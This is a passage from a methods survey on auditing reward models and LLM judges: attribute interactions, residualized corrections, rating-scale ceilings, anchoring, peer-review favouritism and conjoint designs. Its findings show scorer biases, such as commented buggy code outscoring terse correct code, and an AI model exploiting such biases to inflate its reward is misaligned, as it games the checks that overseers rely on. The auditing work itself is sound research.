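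The interaction remained after the correction, as the algebra predicts. The correct and buggy versions of a program have nearly identical format features, so the correction subtracts one amount from both commented cells and another from both terse cells. Both amounts cancel in I. A correction based on format alone therefore can't restore the sensitivity to correctness that the reward model loses when code has comments.

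The correction also raised overall accuracy only slightly, from 56.1% to 56.8%, averaged over two comparisons. Terse correct programs now beat commented buggy ones in 58.6% of problems, up from 50.7%, but commented correct programs beat terse buggy ones in only 55.0%, down from 61.5%. The paper attributes the remaining gap between 58.6% and 55.0% to the interaction. This is doubtful, because the interaction cancels when one average lead is subtracted from the other, and the adjusted leads are almost equal, at 0.125 and 0.119. The gap may be noise, since each percentage is uncertain by about five points either way.

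### Why correcting for length failed

Correcting for length alone shrank some format effects and greatly enlarged others. *When Residualization Helps an Audit* tested this correction by adding a third format, a single bare comment line. The comment lowered the score by 0.227 on correct code and 0.199 on buggy code, while the longer docstring version raised it by 0.083 and 0.154. After a linear correction for the number of characters, the comment still lowered the score by 0.170 and 0.141, and the docstring version raised it by 0.620 and 0.682.

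The fitted slope must have been negative for the rewards to grow, so the correction gave extra points to longer programs. Yet within a problem, the longest version had the highest average score. The slope is presumably negative because problems that need longer programs get lower scores. The zero of a reward model's scale is arbitrary for each prompt, so score differences between problems don't reliably show whether the model favors longer programs.

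More flexible curves helped only a little. A spline left a docstring effect of 0.477 on correct code, and a method based on decision trees left 0.334. No function of length alone can distinguish a bare comment from a docstring of the same length, and this reward model scores the two differently.

The nine-feature correction has a similar weakness when the commenting style changes. The researchers wrote comments in three more styles and applied the correction without refitting it. The table shows the effect of each style on correct code.

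| Style of comments | Original | Residualised |
|---|---|---|
| Style used to fit the correction | 0.083 | −0.041 |
| Docstring listing arguments and return value | −0.159 | 0.195 |
| Comment at the end of each line, no docstring | −1.150 | −0.185 |
| Docstring at the top of the file, extra blank lines | −0.340 | −0.695 |

The first two styles are almost the same length and have the same number of comments, but the reward model favours one and penalises the other. The correction turned the second style's penalty of 0.159 into a reward of 0.195, and the paper concludes that no correction based on these features alone could be right for every style. "Adding comments" therefore covers more than one treatment, and the −0.071 interaction applies to only one of them.

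### Other scorers and other problems

The researchers repeated the audit with a larger DeBERTa reward model from the same project. They also tested the original reward model on 146 problems from HumanEval, another collection of Python exercises.

| | Comments, correct code | Comments, buggy code | Correctness, terse code | Correctness, commented code | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, MBPP | 0.083 | 0.154 | 0.158 | 0.087 | −0.07 |
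| Larger model, MBPP | −0.335 | −0.245 | 0.241 | 0.150 | −0.09 |
| Original model, HumanEval | 1.241 | 1.238 | 0.039 | 0.041 | 0.00 |

The larger model penalises comments, so the main effect of comments has the opposite sign from the smaller model's. Its vulnerable pairing is also reversed, with commented correct code beating terse buggy code only 46.2% of the time. But the interaction has the same sign and nearly the same size in both models, so correctness counts for less in each when the code has comments.

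A scorer can be very badly biased without any interaction between attributes. On HumanEval the interaction is practically zero, but the result is by far the worst of the three. Comments raise the score about 30 times as much as correctness does, and the reward model scored the commented buggy program above the terse correct one in 98.6% of problems.

The direction of a length preference also varies between reward models. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five of them on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A DeBERTa model chose the correct solution 83.7% of the time when it was verbose and 49.5% when it was concise. The other four did better when the correct solution was concise. Among these, a model from AllenAI had the widest gap, with 81.2% when the correct solution was concise and 56.2% when it was verbose. A correction that assumes every reward model favors long answers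 would make these four worse.

Three newer LLM judges did much better than the original reward model on the code audit. *When Residualization Helps an Audit* asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 to rate the correctness of the same 1,412 programs from 0 to 100. The researchers then paired one correct and one buggy program per problem, with comments on the correct one in half the pairs and on the buggy one in the rest. The judges rated the correct program higher in 83%, 94% and 98% of pairs, counting ties as half, against 58% for the reward model. The comparison is not quite even, because the judges were told to rate correctness and the reward model learned from general preferences. Comments made little difference to the judges' choices. When every pair had the comments on the correct program, Opus 5's rate moved only from 97.7% to 97.9%.

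This last set of pairs also shows that correlated factors can make a correction harmful. Comments now coincided perfectly with correctness, so format features could predict 71% of the variation in Opus 5's ratings, compared with none in the balanced set, even though the judge and the programs were the same. Subtracting the predictable part of the ratings cut Opus 5's success rate from 97.9% to 70.5%, and Haiku 4.5's from 82.0% to 50.1%, no better than guessing. The paper's screening rules would have rejected the correction here, but some equally harmful cases in its simulations pass those rules.

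### Cues that depend on subject and direction

A cue's effect can also depend on the subject of the question. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) asked seven LLM judges to rate answers to 4,500 questions from nine benchmarks on a scale of 1 to 10. They added cues meant to leave the content unchanged, such as a note that most reviewers had found the answer helpful, a description of its author, an academic citation, or a claim that somebody had carefully revised it. Each cue had a favourable and an unfavourable form. The table shows the average change in Llama-3.1-8B's ratings on four of the benchmarks and across all nine.

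| Cue | Form | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Common sense (CommonsenseQA) | Biomedicine (PubMedQA) | Social stereotypes (BBQ) | All nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other reviewers' opinion | Favourable | −0.18 | −0.78 | −0.21 | −0.43 | −0.46 |
| | Unfavourable | −1.21 | −2.46 | −1.03 | −1.75 | −1.56 |
| Author's social group | Favourable | 0.02 | −0.12 | −0.04 | −0.50 | −0.19 |
| | Unfavourable | −0.55 | −0.77 | −0.56 | −2.03 | −0.94 |
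| Citation | Favourable | −0.08 | −0.05 | 0.21 | −0.04 | 0.02 |
| | Unfavourable | −0.41 | −0.42 | −1.25 | −1.05 | −0.79 |
| Claim of revision | Favourable | 0.41 | 0.62 | 1.08 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| | Unfavourable | −0.31 | −0.48 | −0.79 | −0.59 | −0.57 |

Each benchmark figure is an average over 500 questions with a standard error of about 0.07, so a gap of less than about 0.2 between two figures could easily be noise. Many gaps are much larger. An unfavourable description of the author lowered the score by 0.55 points in mathematics and by 2.03 on questions about social stereotypes, an interaction of −1.48.

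The reason for such differences is less certain. The experimenters added the cues themselves but did not assign subjects to questions, and the benchmarks probably also differ in difficulty and answer length. Xu, Li and colleagues describe the effect of other reviewers' opinions as strongest on reasoning benchmarks. The effect was strongest on CommonsenseQA and a school science test, but it was below average on school mathematics, which also requires reasoning.

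Testing both favourable and unfavourable versions of a claim separates the effect of making the claim from the effect of its direction. A note that most reviewers liked the answer lowered its rating by 0.46, while an unfavourable note lowered it by 1.56. The average of the two effects, −1.01, estimates the effect of mentioning reviewers at all, and the gap between them, 1.10, estimates the effect of a good reception compared with a bad one. An auditor who tried only the unfavourable note might attribute the whole drop to conformity, although about two thirds of it comes from the presence of a note. For the claim of revision, the average is only 0.10 and the gap is 1.35, so nearly all of the effect depends on whether the claim is favourable.

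Across the seven judges, unfavourable cues lowered ratings by 0.36 to 0.94 on average, and favourable ones raised them by 0.02 to 0.24. The second range excludes the two favourable cues that lowered scores, so it overstates how much favourable cues help. Unfavourable cues still had the larger effect under a stricter prompt that lowered the average rating from about 8.5 to 5.5, so a lack of room at the top of the scale does not explain the difference.

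### LLM-assisted reviews of LLM-assisted papers

An interaction is much harder to establish when nobody has assigned the factors. Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, looked for one in the records of machine learning conferences, asking whether reviewers who use an LLM are especially kind to papers written with one. They classed a text as LLM-assisted if its word frequencies suggested that more than 15% of it came from an LLM. These are the average ratings, out of 10, at the ICLR conference in 2024 and 2025:

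| | Unassisted review | LLM-assisted review | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Unassisted paper** | 5.12 | 5.37 | 0.25 |
| **LLM-assisted paper** | 4.15 | 4.78 | 0.63 |

The raw interaction of 0.38 could reflect favouritism, or it could reflect differences between the papers that drew assisted reviews and those that did not. Adjusting for research area in a regression barely changes the estimate (0.376, 0.221 to 0.532), but the papers may have differed in other ways. Sharma and colleagues therefore compared ratings within each of the 10,945 papers that had received both kinds of review. Ratings in assisted reviews were 0.340 higher for LLM-assisted papers and 0.244 higher for the rest. The interaction shrank to 0.096, with a one-sided p-value of 0.058.

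They conclude that assisted reviewers are more lenient towards weak papers in general, and that LLM-assisted papers are more often weak. To judge quality independently, they set aside one unassisted review of each paper. Among papers that this review scored 3 or lower, assisted reviews scored about 0.4 to 0.5 points higher than unassisted ones, and the gap narrowed for better papers. These low-scoring papers made up 52% of the LLM-assisted papers in the within-paper comparison and 28% of the others. Multiplying the difference in shares (about 0.25) by the extra leniency towards weak papers (perhaps 0.3 to 0.45) gives an apparent interaction of roughly 0.1, even if assisted reviewers do not favour LLM-assisted papers.

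That is enough to explain the within-paper figure but not the original 0.376, because leniency towards weak papers should appear within papers as well as between them. The rest probably comes from differences between the papers each kind of reviewer rated, or between papers that received both kinds of review and those that did not.

Some favouritism remains possible. Within the four quality groups, the interaction was 0.038, 0.082, −0.090 and 0.369, none statistically significant, but the top group had only 29 LLM-assisted papers. Among accepted ICLR papers, the regression estimate is 0.134 (−0.120 to 0.387). However, ratings affect which papers are accepted, so analysing only accepted papers could also hide favouritism. The main text describes the NeurIPS and ICML results as similarly null, but the appendix reports an interaction of 0.183 (0.017 to 0.348) on a six-point scale for NeurIPS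 2025.

Sharma and colleagues also had GPT-4o write complete reviews of 540 ICLR papers. Its ratings exceeded those of human reviewers by 2.248 for LLM-assisted papers and 1.623 for the others, an interaction of 0.625. This is weak evidence of favouritism, because GPT-4o gave nearly every paper a 6 or a 7. A reviewer that gave every paper 6.5 would also appear to favour LLM-assisted papers, because human reviewers rate them lower. Among accepted papers, the interaction was −0.038.

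Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) found contrary evidence in a simulation, *LLM-REVal*. They had an LLM system write papers on the same topics as 100 human-written ICLR submissions. LLM reviewers scored the machine-written papers higher, but human annotators did not share the preference. The system wrote every part of these papers and predicted the experimental results instead of obtaining them, so the papers are quite different from ones whose authors had some help. The two sets may also differ in quality, because matching by topic does not control for it.

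*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial at the ICML conference that assigned willing reviewers either to a ban on LLMs or to a policy that allowed limited use. In 940 papers with reviewers from both groups, the average scores differed by only 0.002 on a six-point scale (−0.067 to 0.071). This average covers all papers, so it tests for general leniency and not for favouritism towards LLM-assisted papers. Many reviewers also broke the rules. A detector classed 48% of reviews under the ban as human-written, against 35% under the permissive policy, so the two groups differed in LLM use by only about 13 percentage points. If using an LLM raised a reviewer's score by a quarter of a point, the trial would show a difference of about 0.03, well within the margin of error.

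## Ratings, choices and the scale of measurement

A reward model returns an unbounded score, and an LLM judge usually gives a whole number within a fixed range. A pairwise judge chooses between two responses, and auditors average its choices into a win rate. An interaction is a difference between the sizes of two effects, so the same judgements can show an interaction on some of these scales and none on others.

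### Interactions that a change of scale can remove

Suppose that markdown always adds 1 to the log-odds that a judge prefers an answer to a fixed opponent. Without markdown, the log-odds are 0 for wrong answers and 2 for correct ones.

| | Log-odds, plain | Log-odds, markdown | Win rate, plain | Win rate, markdown | Gain in win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Wrong** | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.23 |
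| **Correct** | 2 | 3 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.07 |

The interaction is zero in log-odds but −0.16 in win rates, where markdown seems to help wrong answers three times as much as correct ones. Effects can also look additive in win rates but not in log-odds. If the win rate rises by 0.10 from both starting points, the log-odds rise by 0.41 from a win rate of 0.50 and by 1.90 from 0.88.

Geoffrey Loftus, a psychologist who studied memory, warned in 1978 that many published interactions were of this kind. An interaction is removable if some strictly increasing transformation f of the scores makes the difference of differences zero. Write a and b for the scores of a wrong answer without and with markdown, and c and d for those of a correct answer. Removing the interaction requires

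f(d) − f(c) = f(b) − f(a)

If markdown raises the scores of both answers and correctness raises the scores in both formats, a is the lowest score and d the highest, and such an f always exists. One choice has f(a) = 0, any positive values for f(b) and f(c) in the same order as b and c, and f(d) = f(b) + f(c).

A crossover interaction remains under every increasing transformation f of the scores. Let a and b be the scores of a wrong answer in plain text and in markdown, and c and d the scores of a correct answer in the same two formats. If markdown raises the wrong answer's score and lowers the correct one's, then f(b) − f(a) is positive and f(d) − f(c) is negative for every increasing f, so the two differences can't be equal. An auditor has to check the signs for both factors, because a crossover may appear in only one of them. For example, with a = 1, b = 5, c = 3 and d = 4, markdown raises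 the score of both answers, but correctness adds 2 in plain text and subtracts 1 in markdown.

By this test, the interaction of −0.071 between comments and correctness in the 353 programs is removable, because comments raised the average score of both correct and buggy code, and correctness raised the average score of both terse and commented code. But removing it takes a rather odd scale, on which the step of 0.083 from terse to commented correct code counts as much as the step of 0.154 from terse to commented buggy code. A unit of reward would then count nearly twice as much at the top of a range only a quarter of a point wide as at the bottom, and the Bradley–Terry formula gives no reason to expect that.

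Averages complicate the rule because f applies to each score before averaging. Scores of 5 and 5 have a higher mean than scores of 1 and 8, but their squares have a lower mean. An average effect is therefore guaranteed to keep its sign under every increasing f only if one set of scores has at least as large a share at or above every point on the scale as the other set. The same condition applies to each of the effects that make up a crossover between averages. *Measuring the unmeasurable?* (2025) re-estimated more than 30,000 coefficients from over 80 economics papers to see how often this matters in surveys of people. Mild departures from equal steps on the rating scale seldom changed a coefficient's sign, but they made significance tests and relative magnitudes unreliable. This suggests that the signs of main effects are fairly robust, but that interactions are less so because they depend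 on relative magnitudes.

### Floors, ceilings and rounding

A bounded rating scale can create an interaction on its own. Suppose a cue raises a judge's underlying opinion of any answer by 2 points on a scale from 1 to 10. An answer that starts at 5 rises to 7, but one that starts at 8.5 stops at 10, a gain of only 1.5. If the first answer is wrong and the second is correct, the ratings will show an interaction of −0.5 between the cue and correctness, even though the cue improves the judge's opinion of both answers equally.

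The average rating does not determine how far ratings can rise before they reach the top of the scale. If half of the correct answers start at 7.5 and half at 9.5, their mean is still 8.5, but the first half gain 2 points and the second half gain 0.5. The average gain is then 1.25, and the false interaction grows to −0.75.

Rounding causes a similar distortion in the middle of the scale. Suppose two attributes each add 0.3 to an unrounded score that starts at 3.1. The four cells are 3.1, 3.4, 3.4 and 3.7, which round to 3, 3, 3 and 4. In the rounded ratings, neither attribute has an effect alone, but together they add a full point. Averaging over many prompts with different starting scores reduces the distortion, but less so when the starting scores cluster.

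Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *LLM GerryMandering*, an audit of how language models describe people. They took the models' questionnaire answers about 10,000 fictional Indians with six identity attributes, and rebuilt them so that each attribute kept its own effect but no two interacted. They then rounded the answers to the questionnaires' four or five points. After rounding, about 3 of the 738 pairs of identity values in an average dataset departed detectably from the sum of their separate effects. The researchers' own test flagged at least one pair in 20% of 150 such datasets, and the alternative tests did so in 73% to 100%. One alternative test had flagged fewer than 10% of unrounded datasets, though these came from a slightly different simulation. The flags are correct in a sense, because the rounded answers do contain interactions, but they mislead a reader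 who takes them to describe the opinion behind the answers.

*Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* reports that LLM judges' ratings bunch near the top of the scale, with frequent ties. How near the top they fall depends on the judge. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), twelve judges marked essays on the 0–1000 scale of ENEM, Brazil's school-leaving exam, and the harshest and most lenient differed by 219 points. Correlations ranged only from 0.47 to 0.56 and did not reflect this gap, because a correlation is unaffected by how high or low a judge marks overall.

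Information in the prompt can also push ratings so close to the end of the scale that they have little room to move. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) had judges rate answers already known to be right or wrong on a scale from 1 to 5. Right answers averaged 3.91 and wrong ones 2.32. When the judges could see the correct answer, the averages were 4.90 and 1.60. This separated right from wrong answers much better, but a cue that raises scores could then add at most 0.10 to the average for right answers. The researchers used the ratings made with the correct answer visible to define the scale, and had the experimental answers rated without it.

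Floors cause the same problem at the other end of the scale. *CoMPASS* (2026) is a benchmark that measures how far chatbots encourage users to form one-sided emotional attachments to them. Its main judge gave the control conversations an average of 0.289, while a second judge, which rarely gave a 0, averaged 1.207. Both ranked the chatbots almost identically (a rank correlation of 0.98), but the difference between treatment and control was negative in 1 of 24 comparisons with the main judge and in 8 of 24 with the second. The floor effect that the paper gives as the reason can explain only part of this, because a floor can shrink a difference to zero but can't reverse it. The negative results must come from noise or from a different reading of the instructions. *CoMPASS* also suggests that the second judge may have applied one clause of the rubric too widely.

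### A prior score that lowers ratings

When a cue lowers scores that were already high, the cause may be a ceiling effect, since near the top of the scale even random disturbance can only push scores down. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) checked for this in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*. Eight judges scored 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, in 192,000 attempted calls. The judges saw the text alone, with a note that it was a revision, or with a note that also gave an attempt number and a previous score. The previous score was a random number below 4, the threshold for accepting a text, so it carried no information about quality.

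The table compares the longest note with no note at all, in three units.

| Judge | Change in rating | Change in standard deviations | Change in acceptance (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-4.5-Sonnet | −0.706 | −0.44 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.411 | −0.67 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.269 | −0.25 | −4.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.254 | −0.71 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.233 | −0.51 | −8.9 |
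| Gemma-2-9B | −0.072 | −0.18 | −5.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.025 | −0.09 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.009 | −0.02 | +4.2 |

The 95% intervals for the change in rating exclude zero for every judge except Llama-3.1-8B. The note affects Claude-4.5-Sonnet most when the effect is measured in points or in acceptance, but it affects Llama-3.2-3B most when the effect is measured in standard deviations, because that judge's ratings vary so little that a quarter of a point is a large shift. Few of those shifts moved a rating across the threshold of 4, so Llama-3.2-3B's decisions hardly changed.

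To check for a ceiling effect, Kapetanovic and colleagues averaged the results for each of the 160 combinations of judge and text. In 60 of them, the rating without a note was between 3.0 and 4.5, well inside the scale. The note lowered the rating in 50 of these 60, and the average drop across all 60 was 0.227 (95% interval 0.098 to 0.343). That is nearly as large as the average drop of 0.247 over all eight judges, so the ceiling can't explain the effect.

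It is less clear whether the note lowers ratings more near the top of the scale. For each extra point below the ceiling, the drop was 0.211 smaller (0.013 to 0.408). Adjusting for the judge and the type of text raised this estimate to 0.297 but widened its interval to include zero (−0.054 to 0.647). The experiment is good evidence that the note lowers ratings, but weak evidence on whether it affects excellent texts more than middling ones.

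A test without a rating scale, and so without this kind of ceiling, supports the same conclusion. GPT-4.1 sorted 219 commercial messages into three classes, and its accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5% when the prompt presented a wrong label as the previous verdict.

It is uncertain which part of the note lowers the rating, because the note adds an attempt number and changes the layout as well as giving a score. On one piece of creative writing, GPT-4.1's average rating fell from 5.00 to 4.80 with the revision note and to 4.36 with the full note. Whether the previous score was 1.0 or 3.9 made almost no difference. Telling the judge to disregard the note did not help on the one summary where the researchers tried it. The rating fell by 0.457 with that instruction and by 0.429 without it.

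### The same sentences on four scales

Researchers often convert ratings from one range to another with a linear formula, such as adding 4 to move ratings from a scale of −3 to 3 to a scale of 1 to 7. This conversion is valid only if the judge uses both scales in the same way.

Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, tested this by crossing ten judges with three levels of prompt detail and four scales (1 to 7, −3 to 3, 0 to 1 and 0 to 100). Each judge rated 501 sentences for sentiment and 521 for toxicity under all 12 combinations of prompt and scale. The researchers converted every rating to the 1–7 range and subtracted a human panel's average rating. The discrepancy was small on average, at 0.11 points, but changing the scale alone moved it by up to 0.93. Since no combination of judge, prompt and scale was off by more than 0.76 in either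 direction, a shift that large must have turned underrating into overrating, or the reverse.

The scale from −3 to 3 worked particularly poorly for toxicity, with judges overrating the sentences by an average of 0.31. Vaugrante and Hagendorff suggest that judges read zero as "neutral" instead of as the midpoint between harmless and extremely toxic. Prompts that explained each score reduced the problem. The two finer scales did somewhat better than the two coarse ones, with an average discrepancy of 0.08 compared with 0.15.

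These figures describe the level of the ratings, not the effect of any attribute. If a scale raised every rating by the same amount, the shift would cancel when an auditor compared two answers rated on it. But misreading the zero probably shifts ratings unevenly, since it should affect harmless sentences, which belong at −3, more than the most toxic ones. The scale would then also change the difference in ratings between a mild and a severe sentence.

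A yes-or-no format has a similar problem. The same judges decided whether answers to 600 difficult questions matched the reference answers, and were right 96.5% of the time on average. More detailed prompts barely changed this accuracy, but the share of errors in which a judge accepted a wrong answer fell by 28.9 percentage points. Switching judges changed that share by up to 56.1 points. Two judges with the same accuracy can therefore treat borderline answers quite differently.

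### What each remedy assumes

The simplest precaution is to choose answers and instructions that keep ratings away from both ends of the scale, as the stricter prompt did in the earlier study of favourable and unfavourable cues. Individual ratings need to stay away from the ends, not just the average. The auditor must also assume that the steps between the judge's ratings are about equal in the middle of the scale, and that results for middling answers carry over to excellent ones.

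The two-sided Tobit model, a censored model, treats a rating of 10 as "10 or more" and a rating of 1 as "1 or less", and estimates the effect on an underlying scale without limits. *The As-If Machine* (2026) fitted it alongside ordinary least squares in a survey experiment on whether personalised, AI-generated scenarios make distant policy risks feel close, and found no evidence that a ceiling was concealing effects on attitudes. The data contain nothing beyond the limits, so the model has to assume a bell-shaped distribution there. It also assumes that ratings pile up only at the limits, but language models' ratings tend to cluster on a few numbers anywhere on the scale.

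Ordinal methods use only the order of the ratings. For each threshold, the auditor calculates how much an attribute changes the share of answers rated at or above that threshold, which gives nine effects on a ten-point scale. *Efficient Inference for Distributional Treatment Effects with Partially Observed Outcomes* (2026) points out that these effects stay the same under any increasing relabelling of the scale. If none of the nine is negative, no such relabelling can make the average effect negative.

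In *Difference-in-Differences for Ordinal Outcomes*, Yamauchi (2019) developed a method of this kind for survey answers, arguing that the ordinary difference of differences wrongly treats them as linear. Yamauchi also shows that reducing the scale to one threshold, such as "8 or higher", is a poor substitute because it recovers only one of the effects. However, ordinal effects do not show whether an interaction is removable, because each is a change in a probability, and two such changes can differ just as the gains in win rate did in the markdown example.

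An auditor can compare a reward model's raw scores instead of using ratings. Raw scores have no ceiling, and under the Bradley–Terry formula a difference of 1 means the same log-odds anywhere on the scale. This assumes that the formula fits the model well over the whole range, which is doubtful for pairs unlike those in its training data. The same score difference also may not mean the same thing in two reward models.

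For choices, the natural unit is log-odds. *Difference in Differences, Ratio in Ratios, and Ratio in Odds Ratios* (Lee and Lee, 2025) reviews methods for outcomes with limits and recommends logit models, which work in log-odds, for binary ones. A judge that picks the same answer every time has infinite log-odds, so the auditor needs the probabilities behind its choices or has to pool many prompts. Pooling can distort the size of an effect. If two prompts have log-odds of −2 and 2, their average win rate is 0.50. Adding 1 to both log-odds raises the average win rate to 0.61, which corresponds to a gain of only 0.45 in log-odds. A model with a separate intercept for each prompt avoids this, provided the effect is additive in log-odds.

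How the scores are used sometimes determines which scale to choose. A leaderboard reports win rates, so an interaction in win rates affects it even if the interaction disappears in log-odds. In reinforcement learning, the raw reward is the incentive, unless the algorithm transforms it first. When the use doesn't determine the scale, an auditor can calculate the interaction on several scales and compare the results. *Recipe-Matching, Not Equivalence* (2026) did this for a gain in accuracy from 17% to 62% on easy benchmark items and from 57% to 66% on real data. The benchmark gain was clearly larger in percentage points, in log-odds and in the share of errors removed. The proportion of it that failed to carry over to real data was 78.5%, 80.3% and 60.0% respectively, so the direction of the interaction is much more certain than its size.

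### Rating against ranking

Some differences between formats would remain whatever units were used. FairFund-Bench, a test by Martin Lukk of how language models allocate charitable aid, found that models favoured minority applicants when rating requests one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking requests side by side. Rescaling the ratings or the ranks can't remove this kind of reversal, which is a crossover interaction between the format and the applicant's group.

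In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested whether the reversal extends to hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five models. In each domain, they crossed 12 profiles with 40 pairs of names chosen to suggest race and gender. The models rated an application from 1 to 5, accepted or refused it, or ranked four candidates with ties allowed.

They found no reversal. The test fixed in advance compared Black and White applicants in hiring, and the interaction between format and group was 0.01 standard deviations (−0.15 to 0.17). That interval includes a reversal of the published size, so this test alone cannot rule one out. None of the 36 planned contrasts (three domains, four groups and three formats) remained significant after correction for multiple testing. The ratings did slightly favour Black applicants in hiring, by 0.047 points (0.002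 to 0.092), about half the published advantage of 0.090.

A null result is informative only if the audit could have detected an effect. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore planted disparities of known size in the triage rankings:

| Planted disparity | Recovered | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

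The method recovers large disparities but can't reliably distinguish a disparity of 0.05 or 0.10 from zero, and the largest published ranking penalty was 0.067 positions. With more data, the researchers could rule out a penalty of that size in hiring, but not in lending or triage. Rerunning the original aid requests gave effects in the published directions for both formats, but the intervals again included zero. The reversal may therefore be real but specific to those requests. It may also depend on forcing a strict order, which this audit did not do.

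The models could rank candidates equal, and they did so every time four candidates had identical profiles and differed only in the race their names suggested. They also tied every time the candidates differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so the ties are not a special response to race. Because the ties left no differences in ranking to measure, the researchers varied the quality of the profiles to estimate the effect of race. They balanced the design so that each race appeared equally often at each quality level and in each position.

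The balanced design also isolated the effect of order. Being listed first moved a candidate up 0.11 positions (0.03 to 0.18). This effect was 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic effect in the rankings, but the difference between the two is well within the margin of error.

A flaw in the schedule for this smaller test at first made the wording of the instructions seem to matter more than anything else. The schedule had tied certain names to certain applications, so race was partly aliased with the quality of the application. Under the original wording, the applications that now carried Black names had averaged 2.96 and those with White names 3.39. As a result, Black applicants appeared to score 0.32 points lower than White ones (0.22 to 0.42) under one paraphrase of the rating prompt, reversing the direction found with the original wording. When the researchers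 compared the two wordings on the same applications, the interaction between race and wording shrank to −0.01 (−0.07 to 0.06). In a new run that gave every application the same quota of names from each group, it was 0.01 (−0.05 to 0.07).

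## Conjoint designs with many attributes

Ten attributes with two levels each make 2^10 = 1,024 cells. An auditor who wrote every version for 200 prompts would need 204,800 answers, and an eleventh attribute would double that number. A conjoint design avoids this by drawing the level of every attribute at random for each answer and estimating average effects from the combinations drawn, so most cells can stay empty. Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto, in *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis* (2014), described imaginary candidates for US president by eight attributes, which allow 186,624 different candidates. They estimated the effect of every attribute from 3,466 profiles rated by 311 people.

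### From measurement theory to random profiles

The word "conjoint" comes from the theory of measurement. Physicists can measure length by laying rods end to end, but no such operation exists for preferences. In 1964 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey showed that a ranking can be enough. Suppose a person ranks cars that differ in price and speed. If the ranking meets certain conditions, there are numbers u for the prices and v for the speeds such that one car ranks above another exactly when its sum u + v is larger. One of the conditions, double cancellation, concerns any three prices a, b, c and any three speeds x, y, z:

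if (a, y) ranks at least as high as (b, x), and (b, z) at least as high as (c, y), then (a, z) ranks at least as high as (c, x)

Additive scores must satisfy the double cancellation condition. Adding u(a) + v(y) ≥ u(b) + v(x) to u(b) + v(z) ≥ u(c) + v(y) and cancelling u(b) and v(y) gives u(a) + v(z) ≥ u(c) + v(x). A ranking that breaks this condition contains an interaction that no change of scale can remove.

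The market researchers who took up the idea after Green and Rao's 1971 paper mostly assumed that the attributes add up, without testing the conditions, and estimated the numbers, which they call part-worths. Later studies often asked people to choose between products and fitted a logit model:

U = w₁(level of attribute 1) + … + w_L(level of attribute L)

The probability of choosing one product over another then follows the Bradley–Terry formula, with U in place of the learned score. The products usually came from a small, systematically chosen fraction of the cells, so the aliasing described earlier occurs here too.

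Hainmueller and colleagues changed the older method by drawing the profiles at random, so that no attribute is permanently tied to a combination of others, and by defining an effect that requires no model of how people decide. They objected that the older method's estimates are valid only if its assumed model of behaviour is true.

### Part-worths and the AMCE

The average marginal component effect (AMCE) of changing an attribute from level t₀ to level t₁ is

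AMCE = Σ [P(chosen | t₁, r, o) − P(chosen | t₀, r, o)] × p(r, o)

Here r stands for the answer's other attributes, o for all the attributes of its opponent, and p(r, o) for a distribution over both. The researcher has to state this distribution, since a different one can give a different AMCE. The sum runs over every combination of r and o. If the experiment draws each attribute independently, the estimate is the share of answers with t₁ that win minus the share of answers with t₀ that win. A linear regression of the choices on the attributes estimates the same quantity. Molitor, Gosciak and Lindon (2026) point out in *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* that this doesn't require preferences to be additive or linear.

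For an attribute with two equally likely levels, the AMCE has a convenient reading. Let q be the win rate of answers with t₁ against answers with t₀. Half of all opponents have the same level as the answer itself, and against those it wins half the time on average. Answers with t₁ therefore win ½q + ¼ of their comparisons and answers with t₀ win ½(1 − q) + ¼, so

AMCE = q − ½

An AMCE of 0.10 means the answer with t₁ wins 60% of the time when the two answers differ on that attribute. If a judge decided on one attribute alone, that attribute's AMCE would be 0.50, the largest possible value in this design.

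AMCEs and part-worths differ for a judge that doesn't weigh attributes against each other. Suppose a judge always picks a correct answer over a wrong one and looks at citations only to break a tie. The AMCE of correctness is 0.50. The two answers tie on correctness in half of the pairs, so the AMCE of a citation is 0.25. Both AMCEs are well defined, but no finite part-worths reproduce this judge's choices. The AMCEs are easy to misread as showing that a citation is worth half as much as correctness, although no citation would make this judge pick a wrong answer over a correct one. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026), a conjoint survey, warns that differences between attribute effects are not rates at which respondents would trade one attribute for another.

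Part-worths are better for measuring trade-offs and predicting comparisons the experiment didn't include, provided the utility model fits. Auditors can check that fit more easily for a reward model than for people, because they can observe the reward model's score and use it as the utility. They can then regress the score on the attributes within each prompt.

### Marginal means

The marginal mean of a level is the average probability that an answer with that level wins, and the AMCE is the difference between two marginal means. With only two equally common levels, the marginal means add nothing, since they are always 0.5 plus and minus half the AMCE. With three or more, the choice of baseline can mislead. These figures are invented:

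| Format | Judge 1, marginal mean | Judge 2, marginal mean | Judge 1, AMCE | Judge 2, AMCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text (baseline) | 0.40 | 0.50 | – | – |
| Bullet points | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.15 | −0.05 |
| Headings | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.05 |

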